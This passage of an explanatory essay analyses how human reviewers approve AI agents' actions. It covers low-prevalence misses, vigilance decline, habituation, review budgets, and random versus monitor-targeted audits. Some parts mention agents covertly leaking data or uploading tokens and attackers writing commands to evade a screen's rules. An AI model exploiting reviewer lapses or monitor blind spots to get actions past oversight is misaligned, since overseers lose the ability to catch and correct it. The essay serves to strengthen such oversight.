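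Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent this. The meta-analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. They missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic than in the session. A research session differs from ordinary work in other ways too, but this is about as close as the evidence gets to testing reviewers in their real jobs.

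### Attempts to lower the threshold

The formula for β accounts for how much errors matter as well as how rare targets are, so people should miss less when a miss matters more, and to a degree they do. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) found that people detected rare targets better when those targets earned a larger reward. When reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger effect. How far that generalises depends on the size of the rewards, but it is a reason not to assume that high stakes will lead reviewers to fully offset rarity.

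Kunar and colleagues tested whether persuasion could reduce misses. In one experiment, 60 people with no training in reading mammograms looked for cancers in 500 images, 4% of which contained one. After each block of trials, one group read false feedback saying that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they themselves were missing about 40%. This group then missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms and their *d'* was no different, so they had only become more willing to report a cancer. In another experiment, the false feedback covered both kinds of error, and false alarms rose with no fall in misses. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce misses.

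Other remedies a company might try have a poor record. Forcing people to respond more slowly, as greying out the approve button for a few seconds would, did little in the experiments that Kunar and colleagues review. One team proposed that people see the rare target but press the usual button out of habit, and found that letting them correct their last answer, as an undo button would, eliminated the low-prevalence effect. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that other researchers failed to reproduce this, and that one of the original team later published a result showing the effect.

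Peltier and Becker suggest choosing better searchers instead. In an earlier study they cite, three of 40 participants found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own experiment, 141 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Their accuracy correlated at 0.67 with their accuracy on the same task when half of the displays contained the letter. This helps because testing someone on targets as rare as real ones takes thousands of trials. The students who did well also searched for longer before giving up. A company could plausibly test its reviewers in the same way, on a short set of requests with many harmful ones. The results would rank the reviewers but would not predict what share of harmful requests they would catch in real use.

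### Adding more reviewers

Another common remedy is to have several people review each request. Pooling their answers should cancel many of their errors if those errors are unrelated. But when harmful requests are rare, all the reviewers need stronger evidence before they flag one, so they may all miss the same harmful requests.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested this on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. A fifth of the cells to be labelled were blasts. The other images, a third of the total, had known answers and were mixed in with these. After each one, participants learned whether they had been right.

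When blasts were also a fifth of the known images, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts. Pooling nine yes-or-no answers for each image reduced this to 28%, which left much of the bias in place. When half of the known images were blasts, other participants missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, even though the cells they were labelling had the same mix.

The largest improvement came from asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. Epping and colleagues used the known images to correct each person's probabilities, averaged those of nine people, and then corrected the average, which had been systematically too low. When a fifth of the known images showed blasts, the pooled labels missed about 9% of blasts, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Without pooling, correcting individuals' probabilities raised their miss rate to nearly 60%, because an image counted as a blast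 only if its probability was above 50%. That cut-off would be a poor choice for an approval gate. Instead of leaving the threshold to each reviewer, a company that collected probabilities could refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, or set another threshold based on the harm from misses and false alarms.

Pooling judgments can also increase misses. In older laboratory data that the same researchers reanalysed, blasts made up 10% of the images in one condition. Individuals missed 51.1% of them, and the majority verdict of seven people missed even more. If each person independently catches a target with probability *q*, a majority of three catches it with probability *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*), which is lower than *q* whenever *q* is below 50%. Three reviewers who each catch 44% of harmful requests would catch 41% by majority vote, and three who each catch 10% would catch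 3%.

A gate could instead let any one of the three reviewers block the action. They would then catch 82% of harmful requests and refuse 4.6% of harmless ones, up from 1.6%. A single reviewer who became strict enough to refuse 4.6% would catch only 63%, so the extra reviewers would add evidence beyond what greater strictness gives. These figures again assume independent errors, which is optimistic, and using three reviewers triples the reviewing time. The evidence on pairs of searchers is mixed. Kunar and colleagues list double reading among the methods that reduced the low-prevalence effect, while Peltier and Becker list an experiment with two searchers among the failures.

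### When reviewers seldom learn whether they were right

A serious objection to applying this research to approval gates is that people in many of the experiments learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a reviewer who approves an agent's command often doesn't find out.

In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the shift in threshold was much larger, by 0.97 standard deviations, in studies with feedback after every trial than in studies without it. The average shift across all the studies was 1.80, so the shift without feedback would still be roughly 0.8 or more, and in visual search the effect seems to shrink but not vanish. Feedback given only after a whole block of trials made no reliable difference, but all the evidence on that came from one publication.

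When people classify one item at a time, the effect can disappear. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to identify blasts among blood cells, and lowered the share of blasts from half to a fifth without telling them. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell a blast, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed much.

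The results from novices who did the task with feedback first and then without it complicate this finding. Without feedback, their threshold was the same whether blasts were common or rare, but it stayed strict because they kept the habit they had formed with feedback. A reviewer who learned on the job from a long run of harmless requests might do the same.

The effect can even reverse. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. When blue dots became rare and participants weren't told whether they were right, they began to call more of the purplish dots blue. Other participants judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening as threatening faces became rare, and objected to more of the ambiguous research proposals as unethical ones became rare. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. At an approval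 gate, it would mean that reviewers who rarely see a clearly dangerous request start refusing borderline ones, which would raise both their catch rate and their false refusal rate.

Pesenti and colleagues also found a result that runs against the low-prevalence effect, as participants did worse on the more common class. The 226 participants sorted pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth ones, without feedback and without knowing the mix. They correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies when half of the pictures showed one. This fell to 62% when 90% of the pictures showed smooth galaxies and rose to 79% when only 10% did, though the rise was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and distrusted a long run of identical answers, as students do in a multiple-choice exam when the answer is "B" five times in a row. This explanation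 came from an exploratory analysis, and they call it inconclusive.

Which of these patterns appears in people who approve agents' actions may depend partly on the feedback they get. According to Lyu and colleagues, concept change is robust when people lack feedback, don't know how rare the targets are, and have no clear standard for what counts as one. Reviewers at approval gates often get no feedback. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) notes that when a radiologist misses a cancer, the patient may leave the clinic and never be seen again by the researcher who would need to count the error. A leaked password can also go unnoticed. The feedback reviewers do get is probably lopsided. When they wrongly refuse a request, the agent stalls and somebody complains, but after most approvals the work carries on, which is easy to take as a sign that approving was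 right.

Reviewers usually know from approving hundreds of routine commands that harmful ones are rare, and people who know this show the low-prevalence effect even without feedback. For example, the laboratory participants who missed 51.1% of blasts received no feedback in the main part of the experiment, but the researchers had told them before each block what share of the cells would be blasts. Their situation seems the closest match to an experienced reviewer's, and the result suggests that reviewers will miss a larger share of harmful requests as those requests become rarer.

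The third condition varies from request to request. Nearly everyone would agree that an agent shouldn't erase a live database without permission, but whether "clean up old branches" covers branches on the remote server is open to interpretation. For clear-cut harm, then, the most likely result of a longer queue is a higher threshold and a lower catch rate, though the change is probably smaller than in the experiments with constant feedback. For borderline requests the direction is uncertain, so a reviewer could become stricter about them while becoming more lenient about clear-cut harm.

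A new reviewer who had practised on scalex.dev's game, in which about a third of the commands were threats, would expect far more harm than a real queue contains and might refuse too many requests until they adjusted. None of these experiments used requests from AI agents, so the effect on people reviewing such requests still needs to be measured, for instance with seeded tests. These tests can also change the behaviour they measure, because adding imitation threats makes harmful requests seem more common, much as the extra blasts among the known images did on DiagnosUs. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) examines a related technique in visual search.

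## Reviewer attention over long sessions and many requests

The reviewers in the calculations so far read every request that reached them. Real reviewers sometimes click "approve" without reading, and their skill and strictness make no difference to a request they haven't read. If λ (lambda) is the lapse rate, the share of requests that the reviewer approves unread, the two rates become:

*q* = (1 − λ) × Φ(*d'* − *k*)

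false refusal rate = (1 − λ) × (1 − Φ(*k*))

A reviewer who skips half of the requests can't catch more than half of the harmful ones. Better evidence helps only with the requests they read. At a threshold of 1.88, raising *d'* from 2 to 3 increases an attentive reviewer's catch rate from 55% to 87%. With a lapse rate of 50%, the same improvement increases the catch rate from 27% to 43%.

The formula assumes that lapses are equally likely for harmful and harmless requests. A reviewer who glances at every request and reads only those that look unusual will catch more of the blatantly harmful ones than the formula predicts, and fewer of the harmful ones that resemble routine maintenance.

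### What a drop in catches can mean

The reviewer in the running example refuses half of the harmful requests and 2% of the roughly 99 harmless ones a day. Suppose this reviewer later refuses only a quarter of the harmful ones. The table gives three possible explanations.

| What changed | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Wrong refusals in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 2% | 60 |
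| Sensitivity fell from 2.05 to 0.7 | 25% | 8.4% | 250 |
| Threshold rose from 2.05 to 2.73 | 25% | 0.3% | 10 |
| Reviewer approves half of all requests unread | 25% | 1% | 30 |

The figures in the sensitivity row depend on the threshold staying the same distance from the midpoint between the two curves. If the reviewer instead kept refusing 2% of harmless requests, a fall in *d'* to about 1.4 would halve the catch rate.

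Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue that the detection rate alone can't distinguish these explanations. Lower sensitivity tends to produce fewer catches and more false alarms, while a stricter threshold produces fewer of both. Lapses also produce fewer of both, so they are easy to mistake for a stricter threshold. For the last row of the table, the standard formula gives a *d'* of 1.65 and a threshold of 2.33. The reviewer would seem to have become less sensitive and more reluctant to refuse, although they judge the requests they read exactly as before.

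People often use "approval fatigue" for three different causes of worse reviewing, but a break helps with only one of them, tiredness. A tired reviewer gets worse during a session and should recover after a rest. A reviewer who has got used to harmless requests over several months will be no better the next morning. A reviewer with too long a queue has less time for each request, even when rested and new to the job.

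### Vigilance experiments since 1948

Psychologists have studied attention during long watches since Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948, in which people watched a clock-like dial for an occasional double step of the hand. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Mackworth's participants detected fewer targets after the first half hour, a decline now known as the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break, a telephone interruption or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging participants to pay close attention had no effect.

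By 1963, researchers had proposed all three explanations in the table. Broadbent and Gregory found that people's thresholds rose during a watch. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, whose participants looked for brief pauses in the movement of a clock hand, found that sensitivity fell. Jerison and Pickett suspected that people sometimes stopped looking.

Early evidence suggested that a stricter threshold was the main cause of the decline. In the 1970s John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 newer studies and concluded that a stricter threshold almost always explained part of the decline and frequently all of it. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. In the studies Raja Parasuraman examined, sensitivity fell only when events came about every 2.5 seconds or faster and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But in 1995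 See and colleagues found an average standardised loss of sensitivity of 0.71 in a meta-analysis of 42 studies, which covered a much wider range of tasks.

More recently, Thomson and colleagues argued that many of these losses may be artefacts, because people in vigilance experiments raise so few false alarms. Suppose a reviewer's *d'* stays at 3 while their threshold rises from 2.5 to 3. Their catch rate falls from 69% to 50%, and their false refusal rate from 0.6% to 0.1%. In a session with 50 harmless requests, they will probably refuse none of them at either threshold. The formula for *d'* doesn't work with a rate of zero, so researchers often count zero errors as half an error, which here gives a rate of 1%. The calculated *d'* then drops from 2.8 to 2.3, though only the threshold has moved. Calculating *d'* from an approval gate's log could easily produce the same error.

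Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For some participants, the stream included other animals as lures, which caused enough false alarms to measure. Comparing responses to targets and lures, they found that participants' threshold for responding became stricter over time, with no loss of sensitivity. Other researchers disputed both the argument and the method.

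Later studies estimated lapses directly by modelling how detection changed with the strength of the signal. Klein and Feltmate describe one analysis that found all three changes at once. When another team applied the method to a large data set that had seemed to show falling sensitivity, they found evidence of lapses instead. Klein and Feltmate accept that lapses and rare false alarms can produce a false loss of sensitivity, but they think it goes too far to say that no task produces a real one. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still call the cause of the decrement a central question.

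Some of the decline may come from changing expectations rather than fatigue. People may begin a watch expecting more targets than they will get, then become less willing to report one as they learn how rare targets are. According to Klein and Feltmate, an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation. If this is right, part of the vigilance decrement is the low-prevalence effect setting in during the session, and it's not obvious why a rest would undo it. But rest did help Mackworth's participants, so expectations can't be the whole explanation.

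Feedback seems to help with more than one of these problems. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment in which sensitivity fell by a standardised 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it. Participants who received feedback also became less strict than the others as the task went on. As noted earlier, reviewers of agents' actions seldom find out whether they were right.

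An agent at an approval gate waits for an answer, whereas the signals in a vigilance experiment keep coming whether or not anyone is looking. The reviewer can therefore stop to read a request and think about it, provided they notice that it needs thought.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

The most direct evidence about approval gates comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned and published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved the command.

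Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Sampling error alone puts the rate between about 12% and 16%. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. With 90% screen coverage, reviewers like these testers would stop about 12% of harmful actions, compared with 45% in the running example. Players of scalex.dev's browser game did far better, but they knew they were looking for threats.

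The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose one such reviewer handled all 100 of the fleet's daily requests in a single sitting, catching 17% of the harmful requests in the first half and 5% in the second, for an average of 11%. Two people who took 50 requests each would catch 17%, and the gate would stop about 15% of harmful actions instead of 10%. Even then, 83% of the harmful requests that reached a person would get through, because the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, before 50 prompts could have tired them.

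About 86% of the testers did not refuse a clearly dangerous command, which is an upper limit on the share who didn't read it. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code, so some may have read the command and decided that nothing important could break. Others may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. The catch rate in real work could therefore be higher or lower.

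Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, which makes the result harder to interpret. People who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would get the same score with a *d'* of zero, though it seems unlikely that the testers did this. If they refused about 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which Claude Code's users reject permission requests, their *d'* would be about 0.8. But lapses in attention would lower that estimate, so it doesn't show how well the testers judged the commands they read.

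Without the false refusal rate, the cause of the decline from 17% to 5% is also unclear. Testers may have skipped 71% of the requests they would have read earlier, their threshold may have risen by 0.7, or their sensitivity may have fallen by 0.7 while their threshold stayed the same. If the false refusal rate had started at 3%, it would have dropped to about 0.9% with the extra skipping and 0.5% with the higher threshold, and stayed at 3% with the lower sensitivity.

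Individual testers' attention may not have declined. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest. For example, careful testers might refuse 20% of dangerous commands throughout a session, and hurried testers 2%. If careful testers made up 83% of the early group and 17% of the late group, the two groups would refuse 17% and 5%, even though nobody's attention had changed. Placing the dangerous prompt at random would reduce this problem, but Anthropic says only that it came partway through the session.

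Anthropic also does not report how many testers were in the late group. Given the overall refusal rate of 13.6%, they were probably a minority of no more than 300 people, assuming that rates in the middle of a session were between 17% and 5%. A 5% refusal rate among 300 people would be about 15 refusals.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells auto mode and published the experiment in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. Anthropic recorded the decisions, and the difference between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance. But the choice of testers, commands and setting can change the human figure a lot, so a replication by someone without a commercial interest would be valuable. Until then, the result is good evidence that people can miss most of the obviously dangerous commands they review, but weaker evidence that long sessions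 are the reason.

### Decisions at the end of a shift

*Decision fatigue* is the idea that making many decisions is tiring and makes later ones worse. A well-known study found that judges were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or after a food break, though critics argued that it overestimated the effect. If decision fatigue were strong and general, it would be a good reason to expect reviewers' decisions to get worse over a working day.

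Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tested for decision fatigue in 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care. A journal accepted the researchers' plan before they had access to the data, so they couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results.

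The researchers mainly compared nurses on two shifts that overlap in the early afternoon. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls on average, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour and taken four. Both groups received callers from the same pool in an essentially random order. The researchers also compared busy runs of calls just before and just after a break. They expected tired nurses to fall back on their usual rating for each type of call and to choose higher urgency ratings to be safe.

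They found little sign of either. In the afternoon comparison, the odds of giving the usual rating were 1.07 times as high for the tired nurses, with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.20. Their urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher, with an interval from just below zero to 0.10. Before breaks, both differences were in the opposite direction to the prediction. Call length barely changed.

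Andersson and colleagues report that in every test the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as under their hypothesis. That ratio overstates the evidence because it depends on how large an effect the researchers thought possible beforehand. Their analysis allowed for very large effects, which makes a small effect look like none. The urgency result, for example, was almost two standard errors from zero in the predicted direction. The intervals are a better guide, and they still rule out anything but a small effect on these ratings. The main tests each used fewer than 10,000 calls, not the full data set.

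The study also shows how easily a change in the mix of patients can be mistaken for fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight, but different kinds of patients call at different times. Many earlier studies relied on the time of day or the order of cases. A January 2026 review, *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which analysts became less accurate on days when they issued many. Andersson and colleagues object that, in much of this literature, researchers had too much freedom to decide after the fact what would count as fatigue.

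The nurses' results count against the idea that a few hours of decisions generally wear down a person's judgement, but they are much weaker evidence about lapses in attention at approval gates. A typical call lasted more than six minutes, with a patient on the line answering questions, so a nurse could hardly rate it without paying attention. About 16% of rated calls received the highest urgency rating, whereas only one request in a hundred might be harmful at an approval gate. The study also measured shifts in ratings, not missed emergencies. A reviewer facing dozens of nearly identical prompts has a duller job than these nurses, and boredom may matter more than tiredness.

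### Approvals over months

A reviewer may also become more lenient over months of working with an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied this with reviews of agent-written code on GitHub. An agent proposes a change to a project by submitting a pull request, and a person can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these requests.

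Each person's reviews were sorted from first to last and divided into tenths. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while the share asking for changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and didn't change for the rest.

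Yu and colleagues think this is best explained by habituation, where people inspect less after many good experiences. But the agents may also have deserved more trust. Companies updated them during the period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality to rule this out.

They give several reasons to doubt that better code is the whole explanation. The typical size of a pull request stayed about the same, so the work didn't get simpler in that respect. Approval tracked how many reviews a person had done much more closely than it tracked the date, whereas a general improvement in the agents should follow the date. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so people didn't become more lenient about everything.

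These findings don't establish whether reviewers became habituated or had good reason to trust agents more. The lower approval rate for human code shows that the change was specific to agents, which is consistent with either explanation. Experience could also improve the code itself, if people learn which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them. Yu and colleagues rely most on the comments, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). But a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on, however carefully they read. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that is probably waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

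As a reviewer comes to trust an agent, the catch rate falls whether or not the trust is justified, but far more harmful actions get through if it isn't. In the earlier example, the reviewer's best catch rate falls from 84% to 44% when the share of harmful requests falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the agent has improved that much, the number of harmful actions that get through falls from 160 to 56 per 100,000 requests. If the reviewer relaxes to 44% but the agent has not improved, 560 get through. A log of approvals would look much the same in both cases.

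A reviewer's trust in an agent can also be justified for ordinary work but misplaced for the actions that matter most. Months of good code are evidence that an agent usually writes good code, but much weaker evidence about what it will do after reading a malicious web page.

Usage data suggest that experienced users redirect their attention as well as reducing it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. New Claude Code users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something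 goes wrong.

That is a fair objection to the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But interrupting is a poor replacement for approval when an action does immediate damage, because a person watching the output may see a deletion only after it has happened. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. In 32% of cases, users wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also have been different from the start, since people who like working with agents are more likely to reach 750 sessions.

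### Skipping requests on purpose

Lapses in review can come from tiredness or habit, but a busy person may also decide that some requests aren't worth reading. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. The rejection rate for plans suggests that users haven't stopped exercising judgement altogether.

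The two rates measure different things. Users can reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, and a plan probably contains something they dislike far more often than a single command contains something dangerous. Plans also tend to come before the work starts, when people are fresh. Still, a plan explains in words what the agent intends to do, while it is still easy to change, so people very likely read it more closely than their fortieth shell command of the day.

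In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or other connected tools, at 36%. These figures can't be used as lapse rates because they count developers rather than requests. They do suggest that people review actions more closely when the type of action seems riskier. However, an agent that leaks data may well do so through a connection that its user considers routine.

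Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewing code after the agent finishes may not reveal that the agent read a password file while working.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the other developers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Less careful users may run into more incidents, so the gap doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. But it gives little reason to expect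 that warnings alone will make reviewers read more, and Mackworth's participants didn't respond to urging either. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other doubtful responses.

Skipping a request makes sense for the reviewer more often than it does for the company. With the prices used earlier, reading a request in the running example prevents 45 dollars of harm on average and costs one dollar of the reviewer's time. But a reviewer who skips the request always saves that time, while the harm is rare and may fall on someone else. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. It found that they aimed for efficient rather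 than perfect oversight, and that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

That shortcut is harder to use at an approval gate because the command hasn't run yet, so there is usually no result to check. In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what an agent changed, were less likely to approve four types of action without much scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. These developers may just be more careful, or having something concrete to look at may make reading a request seem worth the time.

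## Review budgets: how many requests can be read carefully

A developer who waves through a routine request has usually chosen to. A reviewer with more requests than time has no such choice. However conscientious they are, some requests will have to wait, get a quicker look or go unread. The limit is a simple budget:

number of requests × time needed per request ≤ reviewer time available

The review budget, *B*, is the largest number of requests a reviewer can read carefully in the time available. An effects report like Caper's takes about 36 seconds to read, so a reviewer with one free hour a day has a *B* of 100, just enough for the queue in the running example. Reading such a report for all 1,000 of the fleet's actions would take ten hours. Reading the raw records instead would take 42 minutes per request, or 70 hours for the same 100 requests.

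*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a press report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 pull requests a week and that people still review them. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 325 hours a week, or about eight people working full time. The press report doesn't cover how thoroughly Stripe's staff review the requests.

Requests also differ in length, so it's safer to budget in minutes than in requests. If 90 requests take 20 seconds each to read and ten long scripts take five minutes each, the scripts take up 50 of the 80 minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that review AI-assisted submissions, cites a study of more than 200,000 European patent applications in which those with more claims took longer to examine.

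### What gives way when the budget runs out

Suppose the screen sends 120 requests a day to a reviewer who can read 100. If the reviewer keeps reading carefully, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After 30 days it reaches 600, and a new request waits six days (the backlog divided by the number cleared per day, a relation called Little's law). Naito shows that a cap on review time protects the reviewer from overload, but that the backlog grows without limit whenever the average incoming work exceeds the cap.

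Approval gates differ from patent offices because an agent usually stops making requests while it waits for an answer. If a company has 50 agents and each pauses after making a request, the backlog can't exceed 50. The agents can then work only as fast as the reviewer, which is safe but delays their work. A time limit on requests doesn't solve this, because the system then has to block or allow expired requests without review.

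Delays appear even before the budget runs out, because requests come in bursts. If requests arrive at random and reading times vary around an average of 36 seconds, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 36 seconds when the reviewer is busy half the time, over five minutes at 90%, and about an hour at 99%. A company that wants quick answers therefore has to leave some of its reviewers' time unused.

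When the queue can't grow, reviewers have to read less carefully. A reviewer who gets 200 requests in an hour meant for 100 can either spend 18 seconds on each or read half of them properly and approve the rest unread, which is a 50% lapse rate that has nothing to do with fatigue. Both are harder to notice than a long queue, since an approval looks the same whether or not anyone read the request. Naito favours a cap on review time partly because it turns this hidden loss of quality into a visible shortage that people can argue about.

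Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the workload postpones it by 11.4 years. If an agent fleet doubled its requests every year, doubling the number of reviewers would postpone overload by one year. Naito writes mainly about patent offices, courts and journals, which can't control how much people submit. A company can decide how many agents to run, so it could keep requests within its review budget if it were willing to accept less work from the fleet.

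Research on overseeing AI systems that may be untrustworthy likewise treats human audits as a fixed, scarce budget.

### Reviewing actions at random

If a company can afford 100 reviews for 1,000 actions, the simplest policy is to pick the 100 at random. Suppose the reviewer refuses 80% of the harmful actions they see, which is better than the 50% in the running example. The chance of catching any particular harmful action is then:

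(*B* / 1,000) × *q* = 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%

If there are *h* harmful actions, the chance of catching at least one is about:

1 − (1 − 0.08)^*h*

This gives 57% for 10 harmful actions and 92% for 30.

Those are decent odds for an audit meant to find a pattern of misconduct. If an agent keeps uploading access tokens, the company only has to catch it once to stop the agent, search the logs for earlier uploads and replace the tokens. With one harmful action a day, the first catch would come after 12.5 days on average. Reviewers can also work from the logs afterwards, so no agent has to wait for them.

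The same policy is close to useless as a gate. On average, it stops 2.4 of 30 harmful actions. If each of those 30 would delete a different customer's data, a 92% chance of stopping at least one is not much protection. Even a perfect reviewer would stop only 10% of the harmful actions under this policy, and the reviewer who catches 80% would have to review all 1,000 actions to stop 80% of the harm.

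The 92% is also optimistic, because it holds only if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated. The actions in a pattern tend to resemble each other, so a reviewer who doesn't recognise one as harmful may not recognise any. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the reviewer would recognise all 30 and a 20% chance that they would recognise none. The chance of catching at least one is then 77%, and reviewing more actions could not raise it above 80%.

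### Reviewing the most suspicious actions

A random draw works like a screen that can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones, so its coverage equals its escalation rate, which is 10% here. The screen in the running example also selects 100 actions, but they include 90% of the harmful ones. With the same reviewer, the gate would stop 72% of harmful actions using the screen and 8% using the random draw. The difference could be larger in practice, because the low-prevalence effect should be weaker in the screened queue.

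Targeting matters even more as the fleet grows. The table keeps the budget at 100 reviews a day and the reviewer's catch rate at 80%, under the assumption that one action in 1,000 is still harmful and the screen's *d'* stays at about 2.6.

| Actions a day | Share reviewed | Harm caught by random review | Harm caught by reviewing the most suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 8% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.8% | 47% |
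| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.08% | 22% |

Even a good screen can't make up for a review budget that stays the same while the fleet grows a hundredfold. At 100,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful, the reviewer's queue has room for only about 27 of the harmful ones, because false alarms fill the rest. Jarmak points out that a monitor flagging 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million of them. Those alone would fill the daily budgets of 100 reviewers like this one.

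Some experimental evidence supports targeting. Jarmak describes a 2025 study by Kale and colleagues in which sending people only the cases flagged by an automated monitor raised the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The study tested covert misbehaviour by agents rather than ordinary mistakes, and Jarmak warns that the gain may not hold at other false-alarm rates.

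How well cases are selected for review also affects how much review a company has to pay for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, plausibly because the second system was better at identifying its own mistakes.

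If reviewers see only flagged actions, they miss any harmful action that the screen fails to flag. An attacker who learns the screen's rules can write commands that avoid them, but a random sample could still include those commands. A few random reviews lower the screen's coverage only slightly, because they replace reviews of the least suspicious requests in the queue. If the company moved ten of its 100 daily reviews to a random sample of unflagged actions, coverage would fall from 90% to about 89%.

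Those ten random reviews would rarely catch anything while the screen was working well. The screen misses about one harmful action every ten days, among 900 unflagged actions a day, and the reviews would catch one of these roughly every three years. They are much better at revealing a large gap in what the screen detects. If an update stopped the screen from detecting some kind of data leak and 20 leaks a day got past it, the reviews would catch one in under six days on average.

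Jarmak recommends reviewing a sample of unflagged cases to estimate what a monitor misses. The sample should include the kinds of cases where the monitor is likely to fail. If the sample over-represents those cases, the company has to reweight the results to match the real mix before estimating how much harm gets through.

### How much a longer look adds

So far every review has taken the same amount of time, but a reviewer can spend less time on each request and review more of them. Whether this helps depends on how the catch rate rises with reading time.

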